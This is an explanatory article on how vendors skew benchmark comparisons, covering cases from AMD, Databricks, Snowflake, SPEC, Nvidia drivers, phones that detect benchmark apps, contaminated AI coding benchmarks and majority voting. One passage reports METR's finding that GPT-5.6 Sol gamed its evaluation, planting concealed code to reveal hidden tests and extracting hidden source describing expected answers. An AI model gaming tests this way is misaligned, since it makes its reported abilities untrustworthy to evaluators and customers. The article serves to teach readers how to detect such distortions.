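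AMD defended its choice by saying that developers had widely adopted vLLM and that vLLM did not yet support FP8. The research firm SemiAnalysis found the 40% lead reasonable, because the MI300X can move data to and from its memory about 60% faster, but said that TensorRT-LLM was just as easy to use and responded somewhat faster on the H100. For a buyer this counts against AMD's launch figure, since H100 owners could have had most of that speed by changing programs. SemiAnalysis also expected NVIDIA's next chip, the H200, to perform about as well as the MI300X. A new chip's lead over last year's rival may therefore be short-lived, though its vendor can hardly test against a chip that isn't out yet.

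AMD's lead on vLLM grew from 1.4 times to 2.1 times within weeks. AMD had taken its launch measurements in November and kept improving its software, and it ran the December test on pre-release versions. The H100 ran the same public version of vLLM as before, which was still the most recent. But AMD's engineers had worked on the MI300X's setup in the meantime, and they did not have the same reason to work on the H100's.

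Neither company's figures can settle how well the other's chip performs. In a later test on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, SemiAnalysis found the two chips nearly level when each user received 38 tokens (word fragments) per second. The H100 produced 1,848 tokens per second per chip, and the MI300X produced 1,787 at a lower cost per token. At 78 tokens per second for each user, the H100 was 27% ahead. The test shows that the lead depends on how quickly users need their answers, but it can't settle the 2023 claims because the model and the software had both changed by then.

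### Databricks, Snowflake and the audited record

Databricks and Snowflake both sell cloud systems for analysing large amounts of business data. On November 2, 2021, Databricks announced a record for running TPC-DS, a set of 99 database queries, on 100 terabytes of data. The nonprofit Transaction Processing Performance Council had audited the result, which was 2.2 times the previous record, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021).

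The official filing, TPC (2021), covers only Databricks. The comparison with Snowflake came from a separate study by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which Databricks described in the same press release as its audited result, printed as Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021). The study found Databricks 2.7 times as fast as Snowflake. At ordinary prices it was also 7.4 times cheaper, according to Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks’ Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity*. Nobody had audited the Snowflake figures, but a hurried reader of the release could easily trust both results equally.

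Snowflake ran the 99 queries itself and published the outcome ten days later, in Snowflake's *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). It gave these figures:

| Run | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks, in its audited run | 3,527 seconds | $275 |
| Snowflake, as Databricks had reported it | more than 7,500 seconds | $1,791 |
| Snowflake, in its own run | 3,760 seconds | $267 |

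On these numbers, Databricks was about 7% faster and cost about 3% more. Snowflake's cost fell by a factor of 6.7 but its running time by little more than 2, so most of the remaining factor of about 3 must come from a lower price per hour. Snowflake had used the price of its Standard Edition, and said that the test needs none of the features in its more expensive editions. The choice of edition is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect how fast a query runs.

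Snowflake's rerun also favored its own product. Snowflake reported the better of two successive runs and said that the first, "cold" run is about 5% slower, which matters when the remaining gap is 7%. It also ran the queries on a sample database it had loaded in advance. According to Cusack in *And The Winner Of The Cloud Data Warehouse Benchmark War Is…Nobody*, Databricks objected that Snowflake had tuned this data to get the best results instead of using the raw output of the test's data generator. Cusack works for Yellowbrick, which competes with both companies, and thought the exchange reflected well on neither.

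Snowflake invited anyone to repeat its test with a few mouse clicks. But those clicks run the queries on the same prepared database, so anyone who repeated the test would also reproduce any advantage from that preparation. Snowflake also reported a time of 2,597 seconds on a larger system that was still in preview, though it agreed in the same post that nobody should benchmark preview features. Curated SQL's *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake* (2021) describes how Databricks stood by its results and urged readers to try both tests.

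The two companies had much the same argument again in June 2026. Databricks showed its new engine, Reyden, finishing a set of queries on 100 gigabytes of data in 13.2 seconds, against 22.5 for Snowflake. On one terabyte, it listed Snowflake as "failed to run". Snowflake's *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* (2026) reported 12.5 seconds on the smaller set with Snowflake's own configuration. On the larger set, it reported 28.2 seconds, against 71 for Reyden, and blamed the earlier failure on a timeout setting. The Databricks presentation also listed another rival, ClickHouse, as having "crashed", and ClickHouse's product manager immediately set out to reproduce the test.

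One wrong setting can cause a rival to fail, which is the worst result it can receive. Snowflake's own times also need to be read with care, because it chose the size of its system after it knew the time it had to beat, and it could only estimate what Databricks had used. A result of 12.5 seconds against 13.2 therefore gives little idea of which product does more work for the same money. Reyden was also still in beta, so customers could not yet rely on it for the work being compared.

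All of these disputes began with a setup that hurt the rival, but they aren't a representative sample, because a company has reason to complain only when a test understates its own product. The disputes do show how large the effect of setup can be. In the 2021 database test, Databricks was 2.7 times as fast under one setup and 7% faster under another.

### The same settings or the best settings

Testers often defend a comparison by saying that they treated every product alike. Identical settings make sense when the aim is to isolate one component, such as when testers run the same program and number format on two chips to compare their hardware. But a shared setting can still favour one side, as Game Mode did, or leave out software that one company wrote specially for its product.

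Buyers will use whatever works best for them, so they mostly need to see each product at its best. But tuning can go on indefinitely. Snowflake's founders, who had both worked on database benchmarks in earlier jobs, recall companies adding special settings that raised a score by a fraction of a percent and made the product harder to use. If vendors tune without limit, the test partly measures the size of their tuning teams. A workable compromise is to give each product the same tuning time and allow only settings that its maker recommends to ordinary customers.

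Database researchers have a useful list of what goes wrong when testers don't do this. In *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (2018), Raasveldt and colleagues built mock benchmarks that showed large differences between systems where there should have been none. Their list of errors includes:

- leaving one system on its default settings, or compiling it without the usual optimisations
- comparing a bare prototype with a complete database that does extra work, such as checking for errors
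- timing one system when the data is already in memory and the other when it is not
- leaving out the time that one system spends preparing the data
- tuning a system so closely to the test that it does worse on other work
- failing to check that both systems return the right answer

The Snowflake dispute involved at least three of these: settings, warm runs and prepared data. The last item on the list is similar to Internet Explorer 9 skipping the loop.

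Machine learning had a similar problem before the current AI companies began publishing benchmark tables with their launches. By 2018, researchers had proposed a series of new designs for language models and reported that each beat the older ones. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), used an automated search to tune old and new designs with similar care. The LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, then matched or beat the newer models. Much of the apparent progress had come from the effort researchers put into tuning their own designs. These models were small by today's standards, and the result doesn't imply that later gains were illusory.

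### Copied scores in AI reports

AI developers can copy a rival model's published scores instead of setting up the model themselves. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined how often this happened in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Developers reran all the comparison models under one setup in only 8 of the reports, and they took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22. In 8 reports, another party had carried out an evaluation.

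These counts are somewhat uncertain. Two language models read the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that the quoted passages existed. No human had checked the coding, although the two models agreed fairly well on these questions. The sample covers reports from 2020 to 2026. It leaves out closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as models whose documentation links to no paper, which are probably the worst documented. Strikingly few developers reran open-weight models, even though these are the easiest for a competitor to download and test.

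Vendors can rerun benchmarks on rival models. The French developer Mistral wrote in its report on Mistral 7B that it had rerun every benchmark for its rival, Llama, with its own evaluation software. Every score therefore came from the same procedure, but because Mistral had built it, readers don't know whether it suited both models equally well.

There is a good case for copying a rival's published score. The rival's developer knows how to prompt its own model and wants it to do well, so the score is unlikely to be too low through carelessness. A careless rerun by the vendor can produce a score that is far too low, as happened when the 2700X was tested with some of its cores disabled. Copying also makes it harder to accuse the vendor of sabotage, since the figure is the rival's own. Sometimes the vendor has to copy because it can't run the rival's model.

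The main objection is that a copied score may have been measured under different conditions from the vendor's own. A difference in prompts can widen a lead, as it did for GPT-4o. Copied scores also go out of date, like the GPT-4 figures Anthropic used when it launched Claude 3 Opus. Copying can also make the vendor's own product look worse, if the rival published only the best of several runs and the vendor reports its own average.

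A careful vendor would print both the rival's reported score and the score from its own rerun. If they agree, the reader can trust the setup more. If the rerun is five points lower, the vendor should look for a mistake before publishing and explain any gap that remains. Rerunning the benchmark takes more work than copying the reported score, but for an open-weight model the vendor already has everything it needs.

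### How to check the comparator

Readers can make the same comparison by looking up the rival's own score on the same test. If the vendor's table gives the rival a lower figure, they can then check whether both scores are for exactly the same version. A product name is not enough, because "Snowflake" can refer to several editions and system sizes with different speeds and prices. The test date also matters. AMD's lead on the same software changed by half between its November and December measurements, so even a month-old comparison may describe software that is no longer in use.

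The settings are often in a footnote or an appendix. They deserve the most attention where they differ between the two products, as with the 2700X's cooler, or where both products were given a setting meant for only one of them. A vendor deserves some credit for publishing its settings, because this makes its mistakes easier to find. AMD's launch footnote gave the version of vLLM that AMD had used, which let NVIDIA repeat the H100 run. In the 2026 database comparison, Snowflake found no such details and had to guess them.

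It also helps to know who ran the test and who paid for it. Hiring an outside lab, as Intel did, adds a second check but doesn't guarantee that the testers know the rival's product. The rival is the easiest source of that knowledge, so the strongest sign of a fair setup is that the vendor invited the rival to correct it before publication. AMD would almost certainly have spotted Game Mode on a list of settings for the 2700X. A rival may refuse to answer or use the delay to prepare a response, and a vendor may want to keep its launch secret. But the vendor only has to send the settings it used for the rival's product, without results or any mention of the new product.

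## Tuning the product to the test

Vendors use benchmarks to improve their products as well as to advertise them. Engineers run a test, find the slow parts and fix them. The higher score is deserved if the fix also speeds up customers' work, but a fix that hardly helps outside the test is benchmark-specific tuning. Useful work can gradually turn into this kind of tuning, as happened with Google's browser test Octane.

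### matrix300 and the geometric mean

In October 1989 SPEC (the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation), a group formed mainly by workstation makers, released a suite of ten programs for comparing computers. For each program, testers divided the running time on an old reference machine, the VAX 11/780, by the running time on the computer being tested. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product).

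One of the programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, which are grids of numbers. It spent 99% of its time on a single line of code, according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*. Each number in the answer combines a row of one matrix with a column of another, so the program needs every input number hundreds of times. A processor can reuse a number quickly while it is in the cache, a small, fast memory. But the matrices didn't fit in the cache, so a number had often dropped out before the program needed it again. The processor then had to wait for the much slower main memory.

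Cache blocking splits the matrices into tiles small enough to fit in the cache, and the program does as much as it can with each tile before moving on. The multiplications are the same but happen in a different order, and with tiles of 30 by 30 the processor fetches numbers from main memory only about a thirtieth as often. Case reported in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* that KAP, a commercial tool that rearranged programs in this way, could make matrix300 run at least five times as fast.

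If one program out of n becomes k times as fast and the others don't change, the geometric mean rises by a factor of

k^(1/n)

With k = 5 and n = 10 this is 1.17, so the whole computer appears 17% faster. SPEC later also published a separate score for the six programs that mostly did floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers), and the same change would raise that score by 31%. On one IBM workstation, an improved compiler (the software that translates source code into machine instructions) made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had almost no effect on the times of eight or nine of the other programs. The machine then ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX, but the other programs only about 30 to 140 times as fast.

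Case considered the technique legitimate and useful in many settings, and objected only that matrix300 carried too much weight in the score. SPEC left the program out of its 1992 suite, which had 20 programs. The new programs also read their data from files. Matrix300's data was in its source code, so an aggressive compiler could have computed most of the answer before the timed run began.

Slater (1992) reported that the floating-point score of IBM's top workstation fell from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one, mainly because the new suite omitted matrix300. Sun, which had never gained as much from matrix300, quoted only the new scores for its latest machine. The old suite had therefore inflated both companies' scores and distorted the comparison between them.

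### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

SPEC was less forgiving in 2024, when it attached a warning to more than 2,600 results for Intel processors. The testers had used versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The problem was in one program of the SPEC CPU 2017 suites, 523.xalancbmk, which is based on real software for converting XML documents into web pages and other formats.

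The warning appears, for example, on a result that SPEC (2023) published for a server made by xFusion. According to the warning, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with "narrow applicability". The warning doesn't describe the change itself. SPEC said it would publish no more results with this optimisation, but kept the old ones for reference.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9% on SPEC's speed test and by about 4% on its rate test. The speed test runs one copy of each program, and the rate test runs several at once. Each score is the geometric mean of the results for ten programs, so a 9% overall gain from one program means that it ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09 to the power of 10), and a 4% gain means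 about 1.5 times. The xFusion server's rate score of 385 would have been about 370 without a 4% gain.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the effect by comparing two servers. The newer server had a slightly faster Intel chip with almost the same core design, but its maker used a later compiler without the optimisation. The newer server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on xalancbmk.

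Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC attached the warnings. The server makers that submitted the results may well not have known about it, since they had simply used the compiler supplied by Intel, which also made the processors.

### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

3DMark03 was a widely used test of graphics chips that drew scenes from imaginary games and measured how many frames per second the chip produced. In May 2003 its publisher, Futuremark, examined graphics drivers, the software that passes a program's drawing commands to the chip. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers recognised parts of the test and changed how the chip drew them.

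Testers first became suspicious while using a developers' version of 3DMark03 that let them move the camera freely. When they turned it away from its usual path, the sky ended abruptly just outside the normal view, and in another scene the stars smeared. Nvidia's driver had skipped work whose absence would not show on the standard camera path. It also replaced the test's code for drawing water with Nvidia's own, which produced a similar but not identical picture and more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems.

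Futuremark then made trivial edits to the test, such as swapping two registers (the slots where a chip holds values it is working on). The edits changed neither the picture nor the amount of work, but they stopped the driver from recognising the test. The score of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark called it a 24.1% drop, but that is how far the original score exceeded the corrected one.

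The score of Nvidia's rival ATI fell 1.9% on the edited test. According to The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*, ATI said it had only reordered instructions to suit its chip and the picture was exactly what Futuremark intended, but it promised to remove the changes. ATI had a much better defence than Nvidia had for the missing sky, because ATI's chip did all the drawing the test required.

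Futuremark nevertheless withdrew the word "cheat" within two weeks. After talks with Nvidia, it called the driver's design "an application specific optimisation", as The Register (2003) reported. In the companies' joint statement, Futuremark argued that graphics chips had become so different that each had its own best way of running a program. This is a fair argument for ATI's reordering, but it doesn't explain why a chip should get credit for sky it didn't draw. Futuremark also had business reasons to end the dispute, since it depended partly on fees from hardware makers and Nvidia had left its paid programme.

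The edited test solved the problem only briefly. Weinand found in *NVIDIA Detonator FX 45.23* that a new Nvidia driver had brought the optimisations back. The same model of card scored 4,729 with the old driver and 5,715 with the new one, an increase of 21%.

### Phones that recognised benchmark apps

A phone normally limits its processor's speed to save power and avoid overheating. In 2013 several manufacturers programmed their phones to relax these limits when the owner opened a benchmark app. Lal Shimpi and Klug (2013) reported in *They're (Almost) All Dirty* that one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 recognised certain benchmarks and raised its temperature limits, which let the graphics chip run faster.

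When testers renamed a benchmark "Stealthbench" and ran the same code on Samsung's Galaxy Note 3, the phone lost its 20% advantage and only matched a rival from LG, according to a press report quoted in IPVM's *Samsung Rigs Tests*. Samsung denied rigging the test but couldn't explain the difference. 9to5Google's *Report finds almost all Android OEMs, not just Samsung, cheat on benchmarks* also lists phones from HTC and LG as inflating their scores. Apple, Motorola and Google's Nexus devices appeared to be among the few that didn't, which put them at a disadvantage.

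The problem returned in 2018 with several Huawei phones. The company behind 3DMark tested them with a private copy of its app, which the phones couldn't recognise, and found that they scored up to 47% higher on the public version, which ran identical tests.

These phones ran the full benchmark, and their chips could run that fast, at least for the few minutes of a test. But buyers couldn't get the same speed in a game, because the phones enabled it only for benchmarks.

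### Contamination and practice in AI models

Contamination of an AI model's training data is hard to avoid. Developers train models on enormous collections of text and code, much of it from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions and answers. A model trained on this text may later reproduce an answer instead of working it out. Developers can search their training data for exact copies of the questions, but paraphrases and translations are much harder to find.

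A developer can also deliberately train a model on large numbers of problems that resemble a test's, without using its actual questions. This may teach the model a real skill, as practice papers do for students, or little more than the test's format. This kind of familiarity seems to have affected model rankings on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MathQA.

One way to check whether a model has memorized a test is to give it new questions of the same kind. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems that had been public since 2021. Some families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, by up to about 8 percentage points. Models that were better at reproducing the original questions tended to lose more, a sign that contamination had inflated some scores.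 The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and even the affected models could solve many of the new problems, so they had also learned some mathematics.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites another study from 2024, by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, on two popular coding tests. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to the training data. Memorization is probably not the only reason, since the kinds of problem that appear often in training data may also be easier.

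### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from an older benchmark. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug in an open-source program, and hidden tests check its fix. AI developers soon quoted their scores in most major launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting its scores on the benchmark and asked others to do the same.

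One reason was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One hidden test required a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so it rejected correct repairs that used another name. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

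The other reason was contamination. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the program's developers had added in a later version. The task didn't ask for this parameter, but the hidden test required it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

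These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. GPT-5 could also see the solutions while it questioned the models, although OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been*, in The Decoder, pointed out that OpenAI might gain from the retirement, because a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and readers can compare the models' answers with the original fixes.

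OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have done so without remembering them, because some had weak tests that accepted incomplete repairs. But according to Ganhotra, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 in April had noted signs of memorisation on this benchmark.

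### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

AI models can also exploit a test while they are taking it. In June 2026 the testing organisation METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR gave no percentage. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained concealed code that revealed what was in the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

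METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task that it can complete half the time. The length is how long a person would need, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tasks as more than 100 coding jobs that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model had cheated:

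| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also thought that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

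METR did not accuse OpenAI of training the model to behave this way. For someone reading a table of benchmark results at a product launch, intent matters less than whether anyone checked for this behavior. A vendor that records only whether each task passed will count these attempts as successes, which will raise scores most for the model that exploits the test most often.

### When an optimisation is legitimate

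Vendors often reply to such accusations that their optimisation helps real programs too, or at least belongs to a kind that does. They are often right. In a newsgroup post in January 1996, John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, ranked ways of tuning for a benchmark from sensible to dishonest. He wrote that everybody used benchmarks to find weaknesses in their compilers, and that this was good when the improvements applied generally. He put matrix300 in this category. He ranked optimisations that fitted a few lines of a benchmark and did little elsewhere lower. Lower still, he put a compiler that searched a program for the name "DONGARRA" and, if it found it, treated the program as the Linpack benchmark.

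Mashey's example of an overly narrow optimisation was eqntott, a program in SPEC's 1992 suite. Compiler writers had raised the whole integer score by about 20% by working on a few of its lines. Another participant, Cliff Click, objected that the technique, handling several small values at once, would be right for processing images. Mashey had nothing against a general version, but everything Mashey had seen suggested that the compilers recognised eqntott's code very precisely, and Click largely agreed. Intel's version even contained an error that went unnoticed because eqntott still produced the right answer. A vendor can therefore ship a useful technique in a benchmark-specific form, much like Internet Explorer 9's removal of unused code.

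SPEC (2020) allowed results from its 2017 suites to be published only if the optimisations used produced correct code and improved performance for a class of programs larger than the suites themselves. SPEC acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to tell exactly which optimisations qualify.

The rules for the 2026 suites are more specific. SPEC now bans "benchmark specials" and gives two objective tests for them:

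- An optimisation is a special if the benchmark's name or similar information triggers it, or if it depends on knowledge that could only have come from the benchmark.
- It is not a special if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it.

If an optimisation meets both tests or neither, SPEC turns to a list of less precise indicators. Cache blocking would pass easily. The phones show why the speed test alone isn't enough, because a faster processor helps almost any app, but the owner got the extra speed only when a benchmark was running. ATI's reordering would probably fail, since it depended on recognising the test's own code, even though the picture was correct. (SPEC's rules don't apply to phones or graphics drivers, so these are only comparisons.)

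Intel's Binary Optimization Tool, from 2026, is a harder case. It rewrites compiled programs, including the popular processor benchmark Geekbench 6, to run faster on certain Intel chips. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* reports gains of up to 8% overall and 40% on single workloads. Intel told reviewers about this and left the tool off by default. It also said that the tool skips no instructions, according to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*. The gains come from a real improvement to the program, unlike those from leaving out part of the sky. Geekbench's developers found that the rewritten program used far more vector instructions, which process several numbers at once.

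But the tool supports "only a handful of applications", according to the developers quoted in PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*. Most of a buyer's programs would gain nothing, so the higher score is a poor guide to how they will run. According to Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026), the company first put a warning on every result from the supported chips because it couldn't tell which testers had switched the tool on. It later found a way to identify those runs.

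SPEC's criterion tests whether an optimisation is allowed but doesn't measure how much it helps, which is a weakness for buyers. An optimisation that doubles the speed of one benchmark program and speeds up one real program by 2% would pass the 1.75% test and still raise a ten-program score by 7%. The problem was larger with matrix300. The technique was legitimate, but few customers would have seen their own programs run five times as fast.

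SPEC has no authority over AI benchmarks, but its question about wider benefit still applies. Memorizing the fix for a particular bug in SWE-bench Verified doesn't make a model better at fixing a customer's program. Training that also raises scores on new tasks is legitimate, even if a benchmark inspired it. Cognition's training of SWE-2 seems to meet this standard, because SWE-2 still outscored the model it was built from when both were tested on a harder version of FrontierCode.

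### How to detect tuning

The easiest way to check for tuning is to rename the test program. This exposed the Galaxy Note 3 in 2013 and, some years earlier, an ATI driver that lowered picture quality in the game Quake III to gain speed. Renaming fails when the product identifies the test by its code rather than its name, as Nvidia's driver did. The tester then has to edit the code without changing the work it does, and repeat this when the vendor updates the product.

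A tester can catch a product that depends on particular input by changing the data. For example, the tester could give xalancbmk's program different documents to convert, or change the names and numbers in a mathematics problem for an AI model. The new data may be harder, so the tester should run a rival product on it too. Futuremark could be confident about Nvidia because the same edits lowered competing products' scores by no more than 3%. If one product's score falls much more than its rivals' scores, that is good evidence of tuning, though the tester still has to rule out an ordinary weakness that the new data exposed.

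A set of new questions is the strongest check on memorisation by AI models, but the set needs to be large. Suppose a model gets about 80% right on both an old set and a new set, each with 1,200 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a gap of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions in each set, the gap would have to be about 11 points to be equally convincing. The new questions must also be as difficult as the old ones, and once they are public they can end up in training data too.

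Practice on a test's format also helps a model with new questions in that format, so to measure how much the practice raised its score, a tester needs a different kind of task that calls for the same skill. A company choosing a coding model can take these tasks from its own work, for example bugs it recently fixed in private code that no AI developer has seen. It should read some of the model's attempts as well as count the passes, and keep the fixes and the tests where the model can't access them.

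## Setting the harness, the attempts and the computing budget

One AI model can have many correct scores on one benchmark, because each score describes the model under different conditions. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple video games without instructions and compares the number of moves it needs with the number that people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve scores for the same model, from six levels of reasoning effort and two harnesses, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its launch announcement.

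A vendor can improve its standing against rivals by choosing which accurate scores to publish, or by comparing its own score with a rival's that was measured under different conditions.

### Prompts and reading the answer

The prompt is the text that presents a question to the model. Some testers put a few solved examples before the question, and a "5-shot" score means they used five. Others ask the model to reason step by step, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4o.

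In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared four programs that testers use to run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer choices each. All four worded the prompt differently and used different default temperatures (the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers). Even the two programs that OpenAI had published differed from each other. Epoch then tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Chance alone could produce that range with 198 questions, and Epoch saw similar variation when it changed nothing. On a simple test like this one, prompt wording seems to matter little for models that reason before they answer.

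A faulty setting can change a model's score enormously. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on them. One benchmark cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so it returned empty answers. When the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before reading the answer, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

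The audit found 15 recurring faults of this kind, but the largest score changes it reported are not typical. Changing the software that extracts the final answer from a model's response, for example, moved one score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Switching between scoring multiple-choice answers by what the model writes and by the probability it assigns to each option moved one score by 40.9 points, but the median change was 2.8. An error of three points can easily go unnoticed, unlike one of 80, and is often enough to change which model wins.

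Some of these choices have no correct answer. Suppose a model gives a readable answer to only 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 of them right. It scores 45% if unreadable answers count as wrong and 90% if the tester leaves them out. Missing questions cause the same problem. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. A model that passed 70% of those 477 would score between 67% and 71% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it passed.

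Berriche and colleagues also ran all ten models under one common harness, and nine of them moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight chances to move, which makes this result less striking. The common harness uses an AI judge to read the answers, and the researchers present the harness as a way to find faults, not as the one correct way to run the tests. But many companies choose a specialized security model by its rank on such a list, and the audit shows that the rank can depend on the test software.

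### Several attempts and majority voting

AI models usually give somewhat different answers when asked the same question again, so a tester can collect many answers and submit the most common one. This is called majority voting, and charts often label it "cons@64" (for "consensus") when there are 64 answers per question.

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, and the model picks the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. With an odd number of attempts n, the chance that the majority is right is

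Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This gives:

| Attempts per question | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% |

A model that is right 60% of the time can thus score 95% without being any more capable. Voting lowers the score when the model is usually wrong, because the wrong answer then gets the most votes.

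Real questions often have many possible wrong answers, which helps the model because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over 64 attempts will nearly always pick the right one. Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

Voting can raise some models' scores more than others, even if a tester uses it for every model. For example, two models could both score 60% with one attempt per question. One has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and the other is always right on 60 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the rest. If each question has two possible answers, voting over 65 attempts raises the first model's score to 95% and leaves the second at 60%.

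A tester can also count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. At a 60% success rate, four attempts bring this score to 97%. This is a reasonable measure for a programmer who has a reliable test and can throw away the failures, but a customer who can't tell which of the four answers is right wouldn't benefit from the extra attempts.

Google's launch table for Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, gave Gemini 90.0% on MMLU and GPT-4 86.4%, but the scores were obtained in different ways. Gemini produced 32 reasoned answers to each question, and Google used the majority answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score, reported by OpenAI, came from a single answer after five examples. Google labeled the difference under the scores, and its technical report gave results for both models under both methods. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples and one answer, but Gemini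 led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 answers each. Of the possible pairings of these scores, the launch table used the one that gave Gemini the largest lead.

xAI did something similar in February 2025 with a chart for its Grok 3 models. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Grok's bars included an extension for majority voting over 64 answers, but the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high showed only its score with one answer. Without the extension, both Grok reasoning models were behind. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those compared OpenAI's models with one another.

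### Reasoning effort, time and money

A developer can also change a ranking by raising a model's effort setting, which gives it more computing power for a single attempt. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index after the November launch. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable led only at its "max" setting. At "xhigh", one level lower, it scored 62, tied with its main rivals.

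Higher effort doesn't always give a higher score. On FrontierCode, Fable scored lower at maximum effort than at Xhigh. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. On the other harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. Because the effect of effort depends on the harness, a reader can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

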